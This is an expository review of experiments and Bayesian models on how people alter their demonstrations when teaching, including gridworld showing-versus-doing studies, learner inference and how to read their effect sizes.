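# Do people demonstrate differently when they teach? The experimental evidence

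## The question and a simple model of a teacher

People often do a task differently when someone is there to learn from them. An adult tying a shoelace on the way out of the house makes a few quick movements and barely looks down. When tying a lace for a child who wants to learn, the same adult slows down, makes the loops larger than necessary, pauses where one loop goes under the other and perhaps repeats that step. The shoe ends up tied either way. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) use shoe-tying to distinguish two aims an action can have, changing the world and changing what an observer believes about it. Doing is acting only to complete a task, while showing is acting also so that an observer learns something from the action.

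A demonstration is any sequence of actions that an observer sees and may learn from, whether or not the person acting meant to teach. Gärdenfors (2017), in *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching*, reserves the word for deliberate teaching, in which the demonstrator actually performs the task, makes sure the learner is attending, intends the learner to perceive the right actions in the right order, and exaggerates or slows down some of them. Everyday experience makes the exaggeration and slowing plausible, but it is weak evidence of how large the change is, whether it helps anyone, or whether it occurs beyond the cases that come easily to mind.

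### Inferring a goal from actions

The difference matters because observers interpret what they see as well as copying it. A child who mistook the slow performance for ordinary shoe-tying might conclude that laces need a pause halfway through. To learn the right thing from the pause, the child has to work out why the adult paused.

Computer scientists state this problem precisely using a reward function, which is a rule for how good or bad each state of a task is for the person acting. In chess, the rule is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that nobody has such a rule ready to write down for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. The largest published application that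 Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Unlike a record of movements, a reward function also carries over to situations that the demonstrations never covered.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who keeps to the pavement beside a lawn may dislike wet grass, may be obeying a sign, or may have found that the pavement is no longer a route than the lawn. Standard methods narrow the possibilities by assuming that the demonstrator is only doing the task, more or less efficiently. Under that assumption, a demonstration meant to teach looks like a poor performance of the task. Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) make this point about ordinary algorithms for learning from demonstration in *Pedagogical Demonstrations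 and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*.

The same difficulty arises in assistance models, which are formal models of a machine that helps a person whose goals it must infer from their behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set this up as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. They argue that making a cup of coffee efficiently while the robot watches is an inefficient way to teach it to get coffee. A person who wanted help later would show the robot where the spare supplies are and what to do if the pot is left on the heating plate too long.

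Their toy example about office supplies illustrates the argument with numbers. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that starts with no idea of the values and reads this as ordinary efficient behaviour can tell only that staples are worth more. Averaged over all the values that fit, the difference is large, so the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains about 4 from the robot's choice.

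### Three formulas

To measure showing, researchers need a task small enough that they can list every sensible way of doing it. One such task is a gridworld, a game in which a player moves a marker one tile at a time across a grid whose tiles carry rewards or penalties. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes behaviour in gridworlds with three formulas, each containing the one before it.

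The doer picks better actions with higher probability:

Doing(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ)

The left side is the probability that a person with reward function R takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking a and acting as well as possible from then on, and the sum runs over every available action a′. The parameter λ sets how random the choice is. If one step is worth 10 points and the only alternative is worth 8, a doer with λ = 2 takes the better step about 73% of the time, and a doer with λ = 0.5 about 98%. (Ho and colleagues call λ an "inverse temperature", which can mislead because a higher λ makes choices more random.) Economists use the same formula to estimate preferences from choices. A trajectory j is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its probability, Doing(j | R), is the product of the probabilities of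 its steps.

The observer watches a trajectory and applies Bayes' rule to that doer:

Observing(R | j) = Doing(j | R) × P(R) ÷ Σ Doing(j | R′) × P(R′)

Here P(R) is the probability the observer gave R before seeing the trajectory, and the sum runs over all candidate reward functions R′. A candidate becomes more probable to the extent that a doer with that reward function would be more likely to produce the trajectory than doers with other reward functions.

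The shower picks a trajectory according to what this observer would conclude from it:

Showing(j | R) = Observing(R | j)^α ÷ Σ Observing(R | j′)^α

The sum runs over all the trajectories j′ that the shower considers. At α = 0 the shower picks among them at random. At α = 1 the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the belief in the true reward function that it would produce, and as α grows the shower settles on whichever trajectory makes that belief strongest. The formula is based on one developed for teaching by example in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014). Ho and colleagues explain the idea with even numbers. Someone drawing even numbers at random, with replacement, is exactly as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a beginner who saw the first set would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

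The third formula doesn't penalize effort, so Ho and colleagues have to limit the length of the trajectories that the model considers to rule out long detours. Later versions penalize detours directly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses one in which each step earns its ordinary reward plus κ times the amount by which it raises the observer's belief in the true reward function. When κ is zero, the demonstrator has no incentive to teach and pursues only the task.

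These formulas describe the problem a teacher solves, but Ho, Cushman and colleagues explicitly do not commit to a particular mental procedure for solving it. An adult with a fixed habit of exaggerating in front of beginners could produce many of the same trajectories without calculating anything about the beginner's beliefs.

### Two goals and four paths

A small example, adapted from an appendix by Ho and colleagues, illustrates the formulas. The player starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three tiles wide and two high. Goal X is in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. Each goal is two steps away by either of two paths. The outer path to X goes left and then up. The inner path goes up and then left, so after one step it could still lead to either goal. The paths to Y mirror these.

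Suppose that a doer whose goal is X takes each path to X with probability 0.44. The doer mistakenly takes the inner path to Y, which needs only a wrong turn at the end, with probability 0.10, and the outer path to Y, which starts in the wrong direction, with probability 0.02. For a doer whose goal is Y, these probabilities are reversed. The observer initially thinks X and Y are equally likely to be the goal.

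| Path | Doer with goal X | Doer with goal Y | Observer's belief in X | Shower with goal X, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer path to X | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Inner path to X | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Inner path to Y | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 | below 0.001 |
| Outer path to Y | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

After the outer path to X, the observer's belief in X is 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.02), or about 0.96. After the inner path it is 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.10), or about 0.81, because somebody heading for Y is more likely to take that path by mistake. The shower chooses each path in proportion to this belief raised to the tenth power. To three decimal places the beliefs are 0.957 and 0.815, which become about 0.64 and 0.13, while the values for the two paths to Y shrink to almost nothing. The shower therefore takes the outer path 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.13) of the time, or about 83%, whereas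 the doer was indifferent between the two paths to X.

The direction of this result does not depend on the chosen numbers. Ho and colleagues prove that the shower prefers the outer path as long as a doer with goal X takes it at least as often as the inner one, and a doer with goal Y takes the inner path to X more often than the outer one. The size of the preference does depend on the numbers. With α = 1, the shower takes the outer path 48% of the time and the inner one 41%, and an experiment with a few dozen people could easily miss a gap that small. So if an experiment finds no difference between doing and showing, the participants may be weak teachers in the model's sense, or may not be teaching at all.

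### Literal and pedagogical learners

The observer in the second formula is a literal learner, meaning a human or machine that assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task. A pedagogical learner assumes that the demonstrator chose the demonstration to teach, so it applies Bayes' rule to a model of someone showing the task instead of someone doing it. Some papers call this learner "pragmatic", a term from linguistics. A pragmatic listener who hears "I ate some of the pizza" concludes that there is pizza left, because a speaker who had finished it would have said so.

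Pedagogical learners can likewise draw conclusions from what a teacher left out. In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot knows that walking on pavement is acceptable and has to find out whether walking on grass is too. If grass is acceptable, a person who is only doing the task picks grass or pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always picks grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees someone take the pavement, a literal learner lowers its belief that grass is acceptable from one half to one third. A pedagogical learner lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were acceptable.

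A literal learner can also favour the wrong goal even after seeing an efficient action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider an action that is the only efficient choice for one goal and one of two equally efficient choices for another. However rational the person is, that action can at most double the odds of the first goal. If a literal learner initially gives the first goal a probability of one quarter, the action raises it to at most 0.4, so the learner still favours the second goal when the first is correct. A pedagogical learner can raise the probability further, because a teacher with the second goal would have chosen the other action, which is efficient only for that goal.

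The stronger inference depends on the assumption that the demonstrator is teaching. In the two-goal grid, a pedagogical learner that assumes the demonstrator is showing, with α = 10, is almost certain that the goal is X after seeing either path to X. If the demonstrator was only doing the task, the goal is X only 81% of the time after the inner path to X, which is the probability the literal learner assigned. Designers of machines that learn from people have to assume either that people are teaching or that they are only doing the task, or find a way to hedge between the two.

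### Four claims

"People teach by showing" bundles together four claims, and evidence for one can leave the next untouched.

1. People change their behaviour when they know that someone is learning from them. A comparison between people told to do a task and people told to show it can test this, and in grid games adults do take different paths.

2. The change carries information. An audience might only make people nervous, and a nervous player who wandered onto all four paths equally often would have changed a great deal while telling an observer nothing. Researchers can check for this by running a model observer over the recorded demonstrations and comparing its beliefs with the truth.

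3. Learners learn more from the changed behaviour. Human learners are not the observer in the second formula. They may overlook a signal that the model picks up, or take a helpful detour for a mistake. Only a test of what learners know afterwards settles it.

4. Learners gain further by knowing that they are being taught. This calls for a different experiment, in which everybody sees the same demonstrations but only some learners hear that the demonstrator was trying to teach. Without that separation, a benefit of better demonstrations can pass for a benefit of smarter interpretation.

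### Reading the effect sizes

Studies that count right and wrong answers often report an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so 80% correct means odds of 4. The odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. Gallis and Turner (2019), in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, warn that readers routinely mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. In their example, 73.8% of feverish patients who received a subsidy for a rapid test were tested for malaria, against 51% of those without one. The odds ratio is 2.7, but the ratio of probabilities is only 1.45. The two measures nearly agree when the outcome is rare, below about 10%, and differ more as it becomes more common.

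Correct answers are usually common in teaching experiments, so the warning applies to them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues say that two influences on learners raised accuracy 1.5 times and 1.14 times, but both figures are odds ratios. (Papers often print the natural logarithm of the odds ratio instead, as a regression coefficient β; here the coefficients are 0.40 and 0.13.) If a group began at 80% correct, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise it to about 86%, and one of 1.14 to about 82%.

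For measurements on a scale, such as the height of a movement or a rating of confidence, researchers often report a standardised effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, point out that Cohen considered these thresholds arbitrary. Benchmarks drawn from published results differ between fields. For social psychology, *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65.

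Small samples make any of these figures uncertain. With 30 people in each of two groups, about the size of the early gridworld experiments, an observed d of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 1.

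## Adults showing and doing a task in a grid game

If the showing formula describes people, someone who shows a goal should prefer the path that best rules out the alternatives. Ho and colleagues published the first tests of that prediction in 2016 at the machine-learning conference NIPS. (A preprint posted in October 2026 is the same paper.) They reported another experiment in *Communication in Action*, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* in November 2021. For all of these experiments, they recruited adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and asked some to do a task and others to show it.

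### Three possible goals

In the first experiment, 60 people played in a gridworld with three possible goals, marked %, & and #, and Ho and colleagues analysed 59 of them because one person's data were incomplete. Everyone first played rounds where they had to find the reward without a hint. People in the doing group then read where the reward was and earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. People in the showing group instead read "Show your partner that the reward is at location &" (or one of the other symbols), and their bonus depended on how well a randomly matched partner would do after seeing their moves.

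A player heading for & could go right and then up, or up and then right. More moves on the first route could also lead to #, in the lower right, so the model predicts that people showing the task will go up first. For %, it predicts that they will enter from above. The showing group took these disambiguating paths an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The test statistic corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 1, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.6, so even the low end is a medium-sized effect.

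Ho and colleagues describe the scores for % and & as both out of 3, but their published order of rounds has three with % as the goal and only two with &. If the list is right, the showing group took the disambiguating path about 73% of the time and the doing group about 42%, instead of the 61% and 35% implied by scores out of 3. It would also explain why the score for % (1.73) was higher than for & (1.15), since each is 58% of the available rounds. The comparison between showing and doing holds either way, because both groups played the same rounds.

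The model gave no reason to expect a difference between the groups for #, yet the showing group more often "swerved", changing direction more than once on the way. They swerved in an average of 0.83 # rounds each, against 0.26 for the doing group. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to signal a direct approach to the goal. They noticed the pattern in the plotted paths and tested it afterwards (p = 0.03), so it is weaker evidence than the main result. If the pattern is real, people have ideas about what looks purposeful that the model leaves out.

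Participants adjusted their routes even though an observer could learn nearly everything about the goal's location from where they stopped.

### Which colours are safe

Demonstrators who only want a partner to repeat one route might as well take it efficiently and let the partner copy it. Ho and colleagues argue that to separate showing from doing properly, an experiment needs something the learner can carry over to a new situation. Their second experiment in the 2016 paper therefore used a grid of coloured tiles. A yellow tile ended the round and earned 10 points, and white tiles were worth 0. Each of the other colours, orange, purple and blue, was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which made eight possible reward functions.

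Sixty people took part, and the analysis included 58 of them, 29 in each group. Everyone first practised in the learner's role. Eight times, they learned by trial and error which colours lost them points, then applied what they had learned to a new grid without feedback. Ho and colleagues then told both groups which colours were safe in each round and paid them 2 cents a point. They told only the showing group that another person would watch their moves, without seeing their points, and then play a different grid. They also told this group to expect that partner's winnings on top of their own.

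The doing group took efficient routes to the yellow tile. The showing group went through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and moved back and forth where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues measured the variety of colours with entropy, which is zero when a path's coloured tiles are all the same colour and rises as visits spread more evenly over several colours. Entropy averaged 0.50 for showing and 0.39 for doing, a d of about 0.9 with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.4. After the first step on a coloured tile, 87% of the showing group's visits were to coloured tiles, compared with 82% of the doing group's.

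Showers and doers differed most in how often they returned to a tile they had already visited. Showers did this 1.38 times on average and doers 0.10 times. (The printed t statistic, 2.82, doesn't match the printed averages and standard errors, which imply about 5.8, but either value would be significant.) The standard errors also imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 among showers, so some of them must have looped repeatedly and others hardly at all.

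The points won by the two groups did not differ detectably. Players lost no points for walking on white or safe coloured tiles, however far they wandered, so they could teach without giving up any money. Detours took time, which matters to someone who earns a living from short tasks, but the experiment didn't measure how many points people would sacrifice to make a lesson clearer.

### Why going back and forth is informative

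Looping makes sense because a literal learner updates after every step. Repeating an informative step therefore multiplies the evidence again, even though a second visit to an orange tile reveals no new colour.

Suppose the learner is unsure only about whether orange is safe, and starts at 50%. The player stands on a white tile with orange on one side and the goal on another. A slightly erratic doer might be three times as likely to step onto orange if it is safe than if it is dangerous, so seeing that step multiplies the learner's odds that orange is safe by 3. Stepping back to white is a little more likely if orange is dangerous, so it might multiply the odds by 0.8. A loop onto orange and back therefore multiplies the odds by 2.4. One loop raises the learner's belief that orange is safe from 50% to 71%, a second raises it to 85%, and a third to 93%.

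Ho and colleagues explain that, in general, looping is useful when a player can return to a highly informative action through actions that do not mislead the learner. The border between two safe colours is ideal because a step in either direction lands on a safe tile, so neither step misleads. This calculation assumes a literal learner, who treats each repetition as a new decision.

Human observers may also take repetition as a sign that the player is trying to tell them something. *Communicating through Acting* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Royka and colleagues in which people were more likely to see repetitive movement as communication when no practical goal easily explained it. In the paper's own experiment, 30 students watched one-second clips of an actress making everyday movements, such as drinking from a mug, and rated how communicative each was from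 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 4.23 when she held the object, 3.87 when there was no object, and 5.29 when the object was within reach but she did not touch it. In the last case, viewers could see both the purpose of the movement and that she was not achieving it. A loop in a gridworld resembles that case, because the yellow goal is visible and the player keeps failing to go there.

### Planning over the observer's beliefs

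The 2016 model handled loops awkwardly because it chose from a list of whole paths up to a maximum length, and some participants took more than 25 steps. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) replaced the list with a planner that chooses one step at a time. Like an ordinary planner, theirs tracks where the player is, but it also tracks what a literal learner currently believes. Each possible step changes both. In the 2021 article, they call this belief-directed planning.

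The planner earns κ times any rise in the learner's belief in the truth, the same bonus as in Milli and Dragan's formula, and loses κ times any fall. If we ignore discounting for delay, the rises and falls along a path add up to the final belief minus the initial one. A demonstrator therefore gains nothing extra by confusing the learner before teaching them. With eight equally likely reward functions, belief in the true one starts at 1/8 and can rise by at most 7/8. At κ = 10, the value Ho and colleagues used in their coloured-tile simulations, perfect teaching is worth 8.75 points, slightly less than reaching the yellow tile.

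This also explains when a player should stop looping. In the same simulations, each step of delay shrinks the value of later rewards by 5%. A two-step loop next to the goal therefore reduces the goal's value by about 1 point out of 10, and at κ = 10 it is worth taking only if it raises the learner's belief by about 0.1 or more. In the orange example, the first loop raises belief by 0.21, the second by 0.15 and the third by 0.08, so the player should loop twice and enter the goal on the third visit to the same white tile. A planner that considers only the player's position would have no basis for switching from looping to entering the goal.

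Showers might have visited more colours and revisited more tiles because they played less carefully, and so more randomly, with their attention on a partner. To test this, Ho and colleagues fitted two models to each participant, a doer with adjustable randomness and a belief-directed planner with the same adjustable randomness and three additional parameters. If showers were merely erratic, a sufficiently random doer would fit their paths about as well as the planner.

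Adding three useless parameters would improve the fit by chance by about 3 on the likelihood-ratio scale that Ho and colleagues used. The average improvement was 3.47 for the doing group, which is close to chance, and 13.50 for the showing group. When Ho and colleagues shuffled participants between the two groups 10,000 times, no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one. Randomness alone therefore explains the showing group's behavior poorly, but the test only compares two models and cannot establish that people think the way the better one describes.

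The fitted value of κ, which represents the motive to teach, averaged 5.3 for showers and 2.6 for doers. Even if doers had no motive to teach, estimation errors could have pushed their average above zero, because the fitting procedure did not allow negative values.

### What a risky jump reveals

Walking over the safe colours is a fairly obvious way to show that they are safe. Demonstrators had a harder task in the new experiment in the 2021 article. They had to convey how a mechanism worked, and the clearest way to do so could lose them points. Ho and colleagues recruited 80 people, 39 for the doing group and 41 for the showing group. Players gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper tiles" could carry a player over the next tile. When the jumpers were strong, stepping off a green tile moved the player two tiles 75% of the time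 and one tile otherwise. When they were weak, the proportions were reversed. Everyone practised on 16 grids and then played eight grids twice, once with strong jumpers and once with weak ones.

Both groups knew in each round whether their jumpers were strong or weak. The participants who were showing also knew that a partner would watch and have to say which kind the jumpers were, and that they themselves would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

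Suppose a red tile lies directly beyond a green one, and going around the red tile takes four extra steps, which lose the player 4 points. With strong jumpers, a jump has a one in four chance of losing 10 points, an expected loss of 2.5, so jumping is better than the detour. With weak jumpers, the expected loss is 7.5, so the detour is better. If a sensible player attempts the jump, an observer can therefore infer that the player believes the jumpers are strong, even before seeing where the player lands.

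What an observer learns depends on whether they take that belief into account. Suppose a doer attempts this jump 90% of the time with strong jumpers and 10% of the time with weak ones, and the observer starts with even odds.

| What happens | Odds of "strong" from the landing alone | Odds of "strong" from the landing and the decision to jump |
|---|---|---|
| The player clears the red tile | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
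| The player lands on the red tile | 1 to 3 | 3 to 1 |

The bottom row is the revealing one. An observer who learns only from physical results takes a failed jump as evidence for weak jumpers. An observer who reads intentions can still conclude that the jumpers are strong, because nobody would have tried otherwise. (If the red tile is two squares away instead of one, the reasoning reverses, and only a player with weak jumpers would willingly step towards it.)

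A teacher who expects the observer to learn only from results should jump often, because each jump is another trial of the mechanism. But this teacher has no reason to risk jumping over a red tile, since a jump over harmless white tiles provides just as much evidence about the mechanism. A teacher who expects the observer to read intentions has an added reason to take that risk. Ho and colleagues simulated both kinds of teacher. Both jumped more than a simulated doer, but only the teacher who expected the observer to read intentions made more risky jumps.

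The showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Ho and colleagues conclude that only planning for an observer who reads intentions predicts the full pattern. This pattern is their best evidence that demonstrators rely on an observer's ability to understand why they act, since a general urge to display the mechanism would produce extra jumps without the extra risk.

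The model comparison is less clear-cut here than for the coloured tiles. Belief-directed planning improved the fit by about 32 per person among showers, but it also improved it by about 4.5 among doers, more than chance would explain. Perhaps some doers acted a little as if someone were watching, or the extra parameters captured some other habit. In the fitted models, 18% of showers' moves were purely random, compared with 3% of doers'. Showers were therefore both more informative and more erratic, and the planner leaves a fair amount of their behaviour unexplained.

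The changes did carry information, which was the second of the four claims. Ho and colleagues ran a literal model observer on the jumper demonstrations, and it ended up assigning 8 percentage points more probability to the truth after watching showers than doers. For the coloured tiles, they also ran a model observer that allowed for both teaching and ordinary doing. After showing, it assigned 23 points more probability to the true reward function and 9 points more to the demonstrator meaning to inform. Human observers and a standard learning algorithm also learned more from the showers.

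### One dataset in two papers

The 2016 paper and the 2021 article report data from the same coloured-tile experiment, which had 60 recruits, two exclusions and eight reward functions. The 2021 account of it is therefore not a replication.

The 2018 paper links the 2016 experiment to the 2021 article. In it, Ho and colleagues showed new observers the 464 demonstrations from the 2016 experiment (29 people per group, eight rounds each). The 2021 article reports an observer study that also used 464 demonstrations, from its own coloured-tile experiment. The results match to two decimal places, with coefficients of 0.40 and 0.13 for accuracy and 3.34 and 3.57 for confidence. The article discloses the overlap by listing the 2016 and 2018 papers as preliminary versions of the work.

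The later papers are therefore reanalyses of how those 58 people behaved. They add a better model and a stricter test against randomness, but no new evidence that other people would do the same. The 2018 reanalysis found that the belief-directed model outperformed a model of simply doing the task under seven of the eight reward functions for people showing the task, and under one of the eight for people just doing it. The three papers cover three separate groups of demonstrators, of 59, 58 and 80 people. Overlapping teams of researchers recruited all 197 through the same website.

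### Instructions, pay and practice

Showers had an audience and a financial stake in what that audience learned, and in the three-goal and coloured-tile games they were also explicitly told to show. Doers had none of these. We cannot tell which of these differences changed people's behaviour, because none of the three experiments included a group that knew a learner was watching but had no instruction to teach and no share in the learner's winnings. The results show that adults can teach through their paths when they have a reason to, but not that they do so whenever someone is learning from them.

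The wording may matter most for the coloured tiles. A person asked to show that orange and blue are safe could follow the rule "step on every safe colour" without considering anyone's beliefs, and this would produce much of the extra variety. That rule fits the risky jumps less well, although the rule "use the jumpers the way strong jumpers should be used" might account for some of them.

The set-up also gave demonstrators unusual help. They had just practised as learners, so they knew exactly what a beginner would be missing, and the beginner had only three, eight or two possibilities to choose from. An experienced cook showing a friend how to make a sauce has no such list. The partner was absent during play, so demonstrators had no questions or puzzled looks to respond to. In the coloured-tile experiment, Ho and colleagues paid everyone as though the partner had done as well as possible.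 Clearer teaching therefore earned nothing extra, though participants could not have known this while they played.

### Evidence from another laboratory

No other laboratory appears to have published a direct repeat of the showing and doing conditions by the end of 2026, though a small conference paper could easily go unnoticed. The nearest independent evidence comes from another grid game, the Tacit Communication Game. Two players have separate goals on a board, and only one of them, the sender, knows both. The sender moves a token to their own goal and must use its path to show the receiver where the other goal is. If the receiver gets there, each player earns 10 points minus the number of steps in the sender's path.

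Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, had 58 people play 120 rounds in pairs and then repeated the study with another 62. In more than half of all rounds, senders stepped into the receiver's goal and out again before continuing to their own, and receivers then found the goal 87% of the time in the first sample and 88% in the second. When senders just passed through the receiver's goal on the way to their own, receivers found it 42% and 29% of the time. Part of that gap reflects difficulty, since senders passed through more often when the receiver's goal lay on the direct route, where it is harder to single out. Senders lost a point for every extra step, so they gave up points to be clear, which nobody had to do in the coloured-tile task.

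This study had no group that only did the task, so it isn't a replication of Ho and colleagues' experiment. Its pairs also saw after each round whether the receiver had succeeded, and over 120 rounds they could develop a private code. Ho and colleagues' participants got no such feedback.

Buidze and colleagues also offer a rival explanation of how people choose these paths. People expect a moving object to keep going straight, so a turn is surprising and a reversal more so. In their model, the sender makes surprising moves until the token has marked the receiver's goal, then takes the shortest way home. The sender only needs to sense that odd movements attract attention, without reasoning about what the receiver believes. *Recipient design in human communication* had already used the same game in 2012 to study when simple rules are enough and when senders must take the receiver's perspective.

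*Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication* (Buidze, Yao and Gläscher, 2025) compared the explanations by having 40 people play as receivers with four computer senders. One sender relied on surprise. The other three ranged from one that did not reason about the receiver at all to one that anticipated how the receiver would interpret its choices. Receivers did as well with the surprise-based sender as with the deepest reasoner, and better than with the two simpler ones. The surprise-based sender's paths were also closer to those of human senders than the deepest reasoner's were.

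Informative detours and loops are therefore weak evidence that a demonstrator is working out what an observer will believe. Risky jumps are harder to explain by surprise alone. The surprise model measures how unexpected a move is from its direction and the distance to the sender's goal, and does not account for the risk of losing 10 points on a tile. A straight jump over a red tile towards the goal would be barely surprising under this model, yet people made more risky jumps when teaching. Nobody has yet run the surprise model on the jumper grids, where the two explanations could be compared directly.

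## Whether learners gain by knowing they are being taught

Ho and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by asking whether observers could learn even more from a demonstration by taking the demonstrator's intention into account. To answer this, an experiment has to vary what observers believe about the demonstrator separately from what the demonstrator was trying to do.

### Four groups of observers

In 2018, Ho and colleagues ran this test with the 464 recorded demonstrations from the coloured-tile game, half from showers and half from doers. New participants each watched one animated demonstration by a "partner", judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They gained 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 5 for each wrong one. Half of the observers also read that their partner knew they were watching and was "trying to show you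 which colors are safe and dangerous". The other half read nothing about the partner's intentions. Two people saw each demonstration under each instruction, for a total of 1,856 observers. Half of those told that their partner was trying to show them the colours were told something false, because their partner had only been doing the task.

The odds ratio for a correct judgement was 1.5 for showing and 1.14 for the message. The table converts these estimates into percentages for all four groups, assuming uninformed observers who watched doing were right 80% of the time.

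| | Uninformed observers | Informed observers |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was doing the task | 80% (assumed) | 81% |
| Partner was showing the task | 85% | 87% |

The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of showing runs from about 1.2 to 1.9. The interval for the message runs from 1.00 to 1.29, which only just excludes no benefit (p = 0.04). The message seemed to help slightly more when the partner really was showing, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

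Better demonstrations raised observers' confidence by 3.3 points out of 100, and the message raised it by 3.6, although the message improved accuracy much less than better demonstrations did. Observers who believed they had a teacher may therefore have become more confident than their accuracy justified, but the comparison is loose because confidence and accuracy were measured on different scales.

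It is also unclear why the message helped. People told that somebody is trying to show them something may watch more closely, which would improve their answers for both kinds of demonstration. Ho and colleagues' simulated observers also did better when they assumed teaching, with a broadly similar pattern across the four groups, so the results don't show whether people paid closer attention or interpreted the demonstrations more cleverly.

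The uninformed observers may not have been literal learners either, because someone who sees a partner loop between two colours next to the goal can guess that the partner is trying to teach them something. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of being told explicitly, which may be smaller than the full benefit of assuming that the partner is teaching.

### No gain in the jumper game

The second test used the game in which green tiles could carry a player over the next tile. Ho and colleagues recruited 320 observers, four for each of the 80 demonstrators. Each observer watched one partner play 16 rounds and judged after each round whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Observers could replay the videos as often as they liked. Again, only half read that the partner was trying to show them the answer.

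Showing helped a great deal here. Ho and colleagues write that it increased correctness 2.31 times, but their coefficient of 0.90 corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.46. Rounding can't explain the gap, and the printed test statistic and standard error match the coefficient, so 2.31 is probably the error. The message had no detectable effect on correctness (β = −0.01, p = 0.90). Neither showing nor the message changed observers' confidence.

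Ho and colleagues suggest that the message could help observers less because they were choosing between two possibilities instead of eight. The number of possibilities cannot be the whole explanation, because Milli and Dragan's pavement example also has only two, and assuming that the demonstrator is teaching still settles which is right. Knowing that someone is teaching helps when the demonstration leaves a doubt that the teacher's intention could settle.

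Their other suggestion, that the demonstrations left observers little room to interpret, fits this better. Every landing in the jumper game is direct physical evidence. A literal learner who sees three more long jumps than short ones has odds of 27 to 1 that the jumpers are strong, without considering why the player jumped. Results from Ho and colleagues' model observers also support this suggestion. Watching showers instead of doers raised a literal observer's belief in the truth by 8 percentage points, compared with 11 for an observer who assumed teaching.

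Uninformed observers may also have worked out that they had a teacher. They had 16 rounds with the same partner, whereas observers of the coloured tiles saw one round. In the model observer that allowed for both teaching and ordinary doing, the estimated probability that the demonstrator meant to inform was 17 points higher for people who were showing than for people who were just doing the task in the jumper game, compared with 9 points higher for the coloured tiles. If human observers noticed the same signs, many of them already knew what was in the message.

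However, the two estimates may differ only by chance (p ≈ 0.24 for the difference). The 95% interval for the message's odds ratio in the jumper game runs from 0.81 to 1.20, which includes the 1.14 from the coloured tiles.

### Two corners of a rectangle

In theory, learners can gain a very large amount by assuming that a teacher chose the examples they see. The gain is easy to calculate in the rectangle game of Shafto and colleagues. A teacher thinks of a rectangle and marks points on a board as inside or outside it, and a learner guesses the rectangle.

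Shafto and colleagues ran their simulations on a 6 by 6 board with rectangles 2 to 5 squares long on each side, which makes 196 possible rectangles. Suppose the true rectangle covers columns 2 to 4 and rows 2 to 4, and the learner sees two squares marked "inside", at its bottom left and top right corners. In each direction, five of the permitted spans include everything from 2 to 4, so 25 rectangles contain both squares. How far the learner can narrow these down depends on how they think someone chose the squares.

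| Learner's assumption | Belief in the true rectangle |
|---|---|
| Somebody picked squares at random from the whole board and labelled them | 4% |
| Somebody picked squares at random from inside the rectangle | 13% |
| A teacher always marks two opposite corners | 100% |

On the first assumption, all 25 candidates remain equally likely. On the second, smaller rectangles become more likely, because a random draw from a large rectangle would usually have produced some other pair. On the third, only one rectangle has these two squares as opposite corners. (The teacher in Shafto and colleagues' own model is less perfect, and only tends to prefer the better pairs.)

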